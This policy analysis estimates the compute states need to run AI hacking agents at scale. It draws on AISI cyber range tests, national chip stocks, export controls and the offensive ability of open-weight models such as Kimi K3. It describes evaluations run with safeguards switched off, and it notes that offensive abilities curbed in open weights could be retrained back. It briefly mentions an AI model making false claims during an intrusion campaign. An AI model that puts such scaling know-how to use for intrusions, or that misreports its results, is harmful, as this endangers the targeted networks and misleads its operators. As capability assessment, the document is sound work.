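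Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test range. Both models did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools.

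Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials, so they effectively started with a foothold in the network. Automated controls were running, but no security team was watching. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which leaves an attacker less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access. AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

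The attack on Zero Energy succeeded in all 12 attempts, so more compute could make it faster but no more likely to succeed. That supports Huang's idea of a threshold, at least for one fixed target. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the target. The threshold also falls quickly, since one new version cut the median cost by about 60 per cent.

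At $168 each, 10,000 such runs would cost about $1.7 million. The cost is therefore unlikely to stop a state, but OpenAI will not knowingly sell to North Korea. A state that has to run its own model needs to know how many chips the work takes.

### From tokens to accelerators

An estimate needs a size for the model. Many large models consist of sections called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The parameters in use at any moment are the active ones. Each takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations for each token. Take 10,000 attempts of 100 million tokens each, and an accelerator that performs 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about a fifth of an H100's best speed:

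10<sup>4</sup> attempts × 10<sup>8</sup> tokens = 10<sup>12</sup> tokens

10<sup>12</sup> tokens × 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations = 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

2 × 10<sup>23</sup> ÷ (2 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second) = 10<sup>9</sup> seconds on one chip

The work would occupy about 390 accelerators for a 30-day month (about 2.6 million seconds), or about 3,900 at a tenth of that speed. All 10,000 attempts together take 1/500 of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that the rescinded US rule set as its threshold for training the most advanced models.

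The number of chips depends heavily on the deadline. The table uses GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours as the length of an attempt.

| Work | Accelerators at 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second | At a tenth of that speed |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, in 15.4 hours | 2 | 18 |
| 10,000 attempts, spread over 30 days | 390 | 3,900 |
| 10,000 attempts, all in the same 15.4 hours | 18,000 | 180,000 |

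Real figures could fall outside this range in either direction. A model reads a long text quickly because it processes many tokens in parallel, but it writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory, which leaves the arithmetic units idle most of the time. Large providers reduce this idle time by serving many conversations with each fetch. A small site with a few agents cannot do this as well and may run at a tenth of the assumed speed or less. Long inputs also require arithmetic that the simple formula leaves out, and agents sit idle while they wait for a scan to finish.

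An operator can also reduce the computing power it needs by storing intermediate results. Most of what an agent reads at each step is material it has already read, so the operator can skip most of the repeated arithmetic. This is probably one reason the prices AISI found varied so much. At the developers' advertised rates, a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Using a smaller model also reduces the computing power needed. The open-weight model that AgentFlow used to find browser flaws has 32 billion active parameters, according to Riegler and colleagues, and using a model of that size would cut the estimate by two thirds.

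The example works out at 28 accelerator-hours per attempt, which would cost $56 if an accelerator rents for $2 an hour. That is roughly similar to the prices for GLM-5.2 and Opus. Prices also reflect profit and discounts, so this rough check only suggests that the estimate isn't wildly wrong.

Trent counted about 1.4 billion input tokens for planning alone in one real intrusion from Vapor Panda's campaign, 14 times AISI's whole token budget for an attempt. On the same assumptions, one accelerator would take 16 days to process that many. If all 200 or so targets had taken as much, the group would have needed about 300 accelerators for the 11 days, or 3,000 at the slower speed. Most targets probably took less, and reusing stored results would lower the total further.

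### One intrusion, or thousands at once

A single intrusion needs very little compute. Memory sets the practical minimum, because just holding a model as large as Kimi K3 takes about ten accelerators, which fit in one or two servers. Mythos Preview used 2.5 million tokens to complete, every time, all six AISI test tasks that would each take an expert eight hours or more. That many tokens would take the model in the example about 42 minutes on one chip. Export controls would not prevent a government that has a suitable model from finding ten accelerators for an important target.

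A shortage of computing power could limit a state that wants to carry out thousands of intrusions at the same time. A state that can wait can avoid most of the problem by spreading the work over a month. It can also use the model only for the parts that need judgement. Once an agent has written code that exploits a common flaw, an ordinary program can try it on thousands of machines without using any tokens.

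Attackers sometimes lose opportunities by waiting. When a software maker publishes a fix, it also reveals the flaw, and attackers can use it against each customer only until that customer installs the fix. IAPS cites an average of 20 hours between the disclosure of a flaw and its confirmed exploitation in April 2026, down from 23 days in 2025. A government at the start of a war might also want to act against all its targets on the same night. Only a state that can call on tens of thousands of accelerators at short notice could run a separate agent against each of 10,000 targets in so little time. A state with fewer would have to choose among the targets, or gain access months earlier and wait, as the Volt Typhoon hackers did.

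### Finding new flaws

The search for unknown flaws has no natural limit, because nobody knows in advance how many there are or how long the next will take to find. AgentFlow's browser search found ten flaws and averaged about 3,200 accelerator-hours for each, over a hundred times as much compute as an intrusion attempt in the worked example. Two of the ten were critical because they let an attacker escape the sandbox, which isolates a web page from the rest of the computer.

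Even so, AgentFlow's whole search took only as much compute as about 45 accelerators provide in a month, which a small state could manage. The on-demand discovery that IAPS worries about would take many such searches. Repeating the search every month for each of a hundred products would keep about 4,500 accelerators in constant use, and harder products might take far more.

Mathematical flaws in encryption are a more extreme case. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The model exploited a symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematical structure that nobody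 had used before. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day.

The person supervising the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Running several agents in parallel helped, because one agent rejected the central idea as infeasible while another pursued it and got it to work. A state with more compute can have more agents try the same idea.

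At $2 an hour, $100,000 would rent one accelerator for 50,000 hours, or about 830 chips for the 60 hours. This probably overestimates the number of chips Anthropic used, because its prices cover more than hardware. Even so, a mid-sized state could find that much computing power for a project it cared about. The model was harder to get, since in July 2026 few people outside Anthropic and its chosen partners had access to Mythos Preview.

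The $100,000 result also could not be used in a hacking operation, because nobody had deployed HAWK. Anthropic spent a similar sum on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and Mythos Preview found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. But the attack works only on a version weakened from the usual 10 rounds of scrambling to 7, and it requires the victim to encrypt an impossibly large number of chosen messages. The model made only slight progress against several other algorithms. A spy agency's cost for one usable weakness would have to include the searches that did not produce one.

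In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI later reported a more serious finding (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately discovered weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for encryption that can resist quantum computers, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

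A state that found such a weakness first could gain an advantage that no number of ordinary intrusions would bring. Software makers can fix a programming error in days, but replacing an encryption method across the internet takes years, and messages that spies recorded earlier stay exposed. The size of the advantage depends on the algorithm and how much computing the attack itself takes, neither of which the companies have disclosed.

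The companies have also withheld their methods, the exact timing of the discoveries and the cost. The work may have needed a vast amount of inference, or a modest amount with a very good model. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third with a similar model could too, and the companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. If the model mattered most, a state would need enough compute to train one as good, and few states have that much. If a large search mattered most, the number of chips available for inference would determine who finds the next weakness.

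In either case, a shortage of compute is most likely to hold a state back for long in finding new flaws. A search for flaws can always use more compute, whereas a large surge of intrusions needs many chips for only a few hours.

### Limits that chips do not remove

Someone has to check what the models produce, and this can take longer than producing it. Mythos Preview found the AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it from start to finish and see whether it recovered a key. Most hacking can be tested this way, since a stolen password either works or does not. But trying the password on the victim's system is risky, and Claude's false claims in the 2025 campaign show why a careful agency would want a person to check first.

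Targets also run out, because there are only so many foreign ministries and an intruder who alerts one makes the next attempt harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that better models still cannot reliably avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on Irregular's individual network attack challenges, against 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scored 52 and 51 per cent on evasion. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was hardened too, but the models attacked it from a foothold inside and had no security team to evade.

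Analyzing the stolen material also takes compute. A terabyte of plain text is about 250 billion tokens. Reading it once with the model in the worked example would take nearly 100 accelerators for a month, a quarter of what the 10,000 break-in attempts needed. A model that uses less compute could do the first sorting, and keyword searches could discard much of the material. Even so, a state that breaks into thousands of networks may need more compute to read what it steals than to break in.

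Models already do some of the reading, if Shah is right about how Salt Typhoon picked individuals out of American telephone data. People still have to decide which discoveries matter and act on them. An engineer has to turn a stolen design into a working product, and a diplomat has to judge whether an intercepted message reflects a government's policy or one official's mood.

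## How much computing power states have at home

The United States has most of the world's AI chips, and China has most of the rest. Woodward and Rogoyski put the two countries' combined share at about 90 per cent, citing the *Sovereign AI Index* of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives a lower total, with 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

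Both figures may be right, because Epoch's shares describe where the chips are, while Woodward and Rogoyski write about the computing power that the two countries control. American companies own many data centres abroad. Epoch estimates that five of these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The American share of AI compute is growing. The United States accounted for 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). According to the same report, China has 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the compute, because many of its chips are slow.

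### How researchers count chips

Chips differ so much in speed that researchers convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch's method, which divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, counts as about half an H100. The unit does not account for memory or software, both of which affect how well a chip runs a large model.

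Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where the chips are. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so researchers can track shipments from there and add China's own production. Another method uses chip companies' sales and lists of buyers. It works well for American cloud companies but poorly for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts all mainland buyers into one category and leaves out smuggled chips, which may be a third of the Chinese total. Researchers can also add up the data centres they know about. This misses whatever owners don't disclose, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their Chinese figures from this method as a minimum.

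These methods give only a rough estimate of China's stock. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, which implies a stock of around 2 million. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large sites, finished or under construction in July 2026, had a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, and if China has a tenth of it, its stock is about 4.4 million. Part of the gap between the two estimates is growth in the first half of 2026, and part probably comes from counting unfinished sites.

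Official Chinese figures don't establish how much AI computing power the country has. The state programme to move data centres to the energy-rich west aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaflops (3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second) in 2025, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025). In the 32-bit arithmetic that the plan uses, this equals about 4.5 million H100s. But the target covers all national computing, not only AI chips, and it doesn't measure how much capacity was installed.

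### What export controls have done to China's supply

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It later extended the restrictions to countries through which it thought chips might reach China, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. A month later the departing Biden administration issued a worldwide rule, the same one that set the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold for models. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import, and countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost nothing. The Trump administration cancelled the rule before its main obligations took effect and did not replace it with another worldwide system.

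The United States then loosened its limits on chip exports to China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. A rule in January 2026 let officials license exports of chips up to that level case by case. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

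By late November, the Chinese government was limiting the supply too. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong until Beijing allowed them into the mainland. Beijing had let some through, and several large internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each, but it had not approved large-scale imports. Together, the chips in Hong Kong provide about two thirds as much compute as Huawei will produce this year. If Beijing had feared that its hackers were short of chips, it would presumably have let them in.

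Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. Their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia's own output. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provide less than 4 per cent as much compute. Other estimates are lower. Feith, in a paper published by the Hudson Institute, cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI compute as the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's numbers, since a hundred times 880,000 is 88 million, far more than the 23 million Epoch gives for Nvidia in 2026.

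The controls on machinery and memory seem to have hurt Huawei more than the controls on finished chips. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Epoch's breakdown of the 2026 output shows how Huawei copes:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
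|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, more plentiful memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

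Huawei's 950PR, the most common chip in the table, may suit hacking agents fairly well, because it was designed for the stage of inference that processes input, and agents process far more text than they generate. The advantage may be small if the operator stores and reuses intermediate results.

### Horinger and the Ascend 950

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what China can build with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that its computing equipment uses 170 megawatts. Its computing capacity is about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

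Epoch worked this out largely from satellite images. Its researchers looked for blurred fans on the cooling towers and cars parked outside, which suggest that a building is in use, and estimated its power from the cooling equipment. They inferred what was inside partly from company disclosures and the chips available at the time. They put the site at 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, and they expect 104,000 by late December. The trend is probably more reliable than any one figure. For a building due in 2028, for instance, they took the reported capacity and assumed that operators would fill 76 per cent of the racks, as in the surrounding district.

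Seven per cent of Colossus 2's computing power is still a great deal for hacking. Running 10,000 intrusion attempts at once would take about 18,000 H100s if they worked efficiently, which is less than a quarter of Horinger's capacity. At a tenth of that efficiency, it would take more than twice Horinger's capacity. The site could also train a large model. If its chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, as assumed earlier for an Nvidia cluster, they would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the cancelled US rule, in about 36 days. They probably run at less than 40 per cent, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

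Chinese developers have begun to show that the domestic chips work in practice. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, and it published the code. Running a model for hacking agents is the same kind of work as serving it to the public. DeepSeek's statement doesn't include the number of chips the traffic needs or the cost, and V4.1 Flash is presumably, from its name, one of the company's lighter models.

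Training on Chinese chips is harder to judge. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim and several others. If Meituan is right, Chinese developers can already train large models without American chips, though perhaps not at the frontier. This uncertainty doesn't affect a security service that only wants to run a model.

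### Russia, Iran and North Korea

There is no good public figure for the total AI compute of Russia, Iran or North Korea. Public information is limited to a handful of machines and some facts about electricity. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) profiles 47 countries and territories, including Russia but not Iran or North Korea. American export controls on chips cover all three countries, and none of them can make a modern AI accelerator at home.

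Russia disclosed its largest AI machines before it invaded Ukraine. In November 2021 the TOP500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers, included three machines from the internet company Yandex and a new one from Sberbank, the state-controlled bank. Together they had about 4,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or roughly 1,400 H100-equivalents. Machines of that size could complete 10,000 intrusion attempts in a little over eight days at the efficient speed, or in nearly three months at the slow speed. They could also hold about 250 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3 in memory.

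Five years later those chips are old, and some will have failed. Russia has also imported others through third countries since 2022, but outsiders cannot say with confidence how many. The true stock could be several times the 2021 figure. Russia cannot replace imports with its own production, since its most advanced chipmaker, Mikron, works at roughly 90 nanometres, a standard that leading factories reached around 2003. Electricity is unlikely to limit a Russian hacking unit, since the country's grid supports a large cryptocurrency-mining industry.

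There is less public information about Iran's computing power. In 2021 its government unveiled Simorgh, a 0.56-petaflop supercomputer at Amirkabir University in Tehran. Eight to sixteen H100s can match it in the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use. Simorgh was built for research rather than for running language models, so it is a poor guide to what Iran's security services have, but it suggests that the country had little computing power to show publicly at the time. Iran is also short of electricity. In December 2024 the government closed schools and offices across much of the country to save power and gas, and war followed in 2026. A few hundred accelerators would add very little to demand on the national grid, but a site like Horinger would compete with homes and hospitals for electricity.

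North Korea has no known equivalent of Iran's Simorgh supercomputer. United Nations sanctions have banned sales of electrical machinery to the country since 2017, so any accelerators there arrived illegally or before the ban. South Korea's statistics office estimates that the North generates about 25 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of less than 3 gigawatts for 26 million people.

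Even so, neither power nor money would stop North Korea from running a modest number of chips. The 390 accelerators that could run a month of 10,000 attempts need about half a megawatt, which one large diesel generator can supply. At the $40,000 each that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300s, they would cost about $16 million, a quarter of one per cent of what North Korean hackers took from Binance in October. The difficulty is finding a seller, getting the chips into the country, and obtaining the engineers and spare parts to keep them working. It is not known whether North Korea has managed this.

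### Britain and Israel

Allies of the United States can buy chips legally, but they may still control few of them. Britain has a National Cyber Force that carries out offensive operations. Britain's best-known public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 H100-generation Nvidia chips and opened fully in 2025. If the government used the whole machine, it could complete 10,000 attempts in about two days at the efficient speed, or three weeks at the slow one. But Isambard-AI serves researchers, and Britain's intelligence agencies keep secret what they run on their own premises.

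Israel has one of the world's most capable cyber forces, Unit 8200, and a strong chip-design industry. Israel-1, one of the country's largest AI computers when it was built, had 2,048 H100s, but Nvidia owns it and uses it for its own development. The Israeli military has relied on American cloud companies. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had used Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Israel is a close American ally, and Microsoft, not the US government, cut off the services.

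Cases like this are why Liu and Turobov count a country's companies separately from what happens on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they record in the AI supply chain, but only one of these is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, as its own firms hold one position and four are on its territory. Neither kind of connection proves government control.

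### What a security service can claim

A national total includes chips that are already in use, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects China's shortage to worsen as demand grows. In ordinary times, a ministry that took a large share would slow the companies its government is trying to promote. Taking a small share would slow them much less. If China has 2 million H100-equivalents, 390 of them are 0.02 per cent, and even 18,000 are less than 1 per cent. Chatbot traffic also falls at night, which leaves capacity that a state could use without displacing anyone.

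In a crisis the Chinese government could claim far more computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the US advantage in AI compute at nine to one and considers the objection that China might be able to pool its compute when the United States could not. Pooling would help Chinese laboratories more than Chinese hackers, because the hackers' agents don't need to run at the same site. The hackers also might not get priority, since other parts of the state would want the chips for tasks such as analysing satellite images or translating intercepted messages.

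Secrecy reduces the usable amount further. An agency that runs its agents in a commercial data centre exposes its targets and tools to the operator's staff, and to any foreign spy who has broken into the operator's systems. Agencies that care about this keep their own isolated machines, which they have to buy before they need them. A private contractor that hacks for a Chinese ministry will probably worry less about exposure. Vapor Panda used DeepSeek and a commercial model.

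Foreign ownership weakens an American ally's claim on the chips in its territory, but it is less of a problem for China and Russia. No government publishes how much AI compute its security services hold, so estimates of their share are guesses. For China, a rough guess is enough, because even a thousandth of the national stock would be at least 2,000 H100-equivalents.

### Thresholds a state can aim for

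Leicht distinguishes four levels of national compute. The lowest is enough to run specialised models for tasks too sensitive or too important to send abroad. Hacking is an obvious candidate on both grounds. A state at this level needs a secure site and tens to thousands of accelerators.

The next level is enough compute to run all the country's AI, including what its companies and citizens use. Leicht doubts this is a sensible goal for most states, because domestic data centres often cost more to run than foreign ones and nobody knows how much inference a country will want. That much compute would give a hacking unit a large reserve in an emergency, but a unit with its own machines doesn't need it.

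A state might also train specialised models, such as one that looks for flaws in a rival's industrial equipment. This can take more or less compute than running all domestic AI, depending on the model, but it requires newer chips. Adapting an existing open-weight model takes much less compute than training one from scratch, and a machine like Isambard-AI could do it.

Training a frontier model is the highest level. The 30,000 H100s in the earlier training example would no longer be enough, since Colossus 2 could do nearly 40 times as much work in the same time at the same efficiency. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research that the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a country takes two years to build a cluster, training a frontier model will cost four to twelve times as much by the time the cluster is finished.

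Leicht wrote in 2025 that most middle powers with ambitious plans were aiming for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years. That is far more than a cyber force needs but too little to keep up with the leading developers. Few of these plans had special provisions for security. The exception in scale was the United Arab Emirates, which Leicht thought might, in the best case, get about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026 under a deal with the United States. China seems to have had as many at the end of 2025. All of the Emirates' chips under the deal would come from American suppliers, so the United States could limit their replacement even if the Emirates seized them.

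### Where a shortage at home limits hacking

The table compares each country's stock with the needs worked out earlier. The ranges reflect efficient and inefficient use of the chips, and "one night" is again 15.4 hours.

| Country | Stock, in H100-equivalents | 10,000 attempts in a month (390 to 3,900) | 10,000 attempts in one night (18,000 to 180,000) | Training at 10<sup>26</sup> in three months (about 30,000) |
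|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 30 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Roughly 2 to 4 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | 5,400 in its best-known public machine; total much larger | Yes | Not on that machine | Not on that machine |
| Israel | No good figure | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Russia | About 1,400 in the main machines of 2021; present total unknown | Yes, if the chips run efficiently | Not on those machines | Not on those machines |
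| Iran | No good figure | Unknown | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| North Korea | No good figure | Unknown | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

For China, a shortage of chips does not limit intrusions at any scale its hackers are likely to attempt. Even 10,000 inefficient agents working on one night would use at most a tenth of the national stock, so Huang's claim that China has enough compute is well supported for intrusions. The shortage does limit open-ended work such as finding unknown flaws. If American developers or agencies devoted the same share of their chips to this work as China did, they could search roughly ten times as much software, and China's pipeline of human researchers would have to make up the difference.

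Russia probably has enough computing power at home to run a steady campaign, but not a surge against thousands of targets. It would instead have to prepare access months ahead, as its hackers have long done. The monthly search of a hundred products for flaws would take about three times the compute that Russia's main machines offered in 2021, but a Russian agency could search two or three particular products.

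Iran and North Korea may lack enough suitable chips even for a month-long campaign, and export controls and sanctions plausibly do restrict what their security services can run at home. These measures limit the number of attacks much more than the ability to run a model at all. One copy of a very large model needs about ten accelerators, which would be easy to hide from any count of national computing power. With those, either state could attack a few chosen targets at a time, or more with a smaller model.

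## Whether open-weight models are good enough

A state that runs an open-weight model on its own chips keeps its prompts private, and no foreign company can switch the model off, but the model is weaker than the best American ones. If the gap is small, barring a country from the American models does little to hinder its hackers, but if it is large, even a government with plenty of chips lacks capabilities it can't easily buy.

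### The July 2026 tests of Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested Kimi K3 together with AISI in July 2026, days before Moonshot AI published the weights. One of the tests was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, in which a model tries to write a working attack for each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets credit for progress, from making the program crash to running code of the attacker's choice.

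In a test of cyberattack ability, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model, scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Its whole score came from partial progress, such as causing a crash, which does not by itself give an intruder control of a machine.

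Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

A state can make up for some of this with more compute. If each attempt succeeds one time in ten, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, provided that the failures are independent and nobody notices them. That is about six times as many attempts per success as the best models need, which is feasible against a careless target. But a model that fails on all 41 browser flaws may keep failing however often it tries, and the state would then need better human exploit writers or a better model.

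CAISI calls the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two institutes could run, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. The network result is also uncertain, because a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent could plausibly produce one success in ten attempts. The network also had no defenders.

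The institutes also tested the American models with their safeguards off. A hacker using the public versions will meet refusals, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. For a hacker who cannot get around the American safeguards, the practical gap is therefore smaller than the gap in scores.

Irregular's separate tests, reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, had similar results. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. When it looked for new flaws, it did relevant work but never reached a confirmed security impact. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness on exploits.

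### Kimi K3.1 Pro

These results went out of date within months. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security.

One of these ranges, called Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, and weaker login methods are disabled, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts per model are too few to show which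 is better. Faisal reports that a successful run with Kimi cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, the total cost per success, including failures, was about $140.

Neither model finished Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into on every completed run. AISI had accidentally given the OpenAI models extra access, so the comparison may not be exact, but it suggests that a sizeable gap remains between the best open-weight and closed models. That gap does not show up in scores on ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that its model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

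AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities. AISI nevertheless found that the model matched Mythos 5 and refused none of the tasks. The curbs may have been mild, or the model might have done even better without them. A state could also restore some of the lost ability by training the model on records of its own past intrusions, since it has the weights.

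Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The underlying model is the same, so K3.1 Pro should need about the same hardware. A state that had set up accelerators for Kimi K3 in July could have moved to K3.1 Pro in November by downloading a new file.

The Chinese security company 360 also claims to match Mythos. Outsiders can check such a claim by running the system on the same ranges or by asking software makers to confirm the flaws it finds. The AISI and CAISI assessments described here cover models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes GLM, but not 360's system, so they don't test this claim. Even if the claim is right, a system that 360 keeps to itself would help only China's hackers.

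### The hardware for one copy

Kimi K3 doesn't fit in the memory of eight 192-gigabyte accelerators, which hold 1,536 gigabytes in total. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the published files and measured 1,560.94 gigabytes. At 4 bits per parameter, the model should take up only 1,400 gigabytes, but the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of parameters, and developers usually keep some layers at higher precision.

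The model needs memory for each conversation as well as for its weights. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a free program for running models, gives a minimum of eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or sixteen of the older B200s. AMD (2026) ran the model on eight of its own MI355X chips. Hyperstack used 32 H100s, which are not on vLLM's list of recommended hardware.

| Accelerators | Total memory | Left over after loading the weights |
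|---|---|---|
| 8 with 192 GB each (B200) | 1.54 TB | None; about 25 GB too small |
| 8 with 288 GB each (B300 or MI355X) | 2.30 TB | 0.74 TB |
| 16 with 192 GB each (B200) | 3.07 TB | 1.51 TB |
| 32 with 80 GB each (H100) | 2.56 TB | 1.00 TB |

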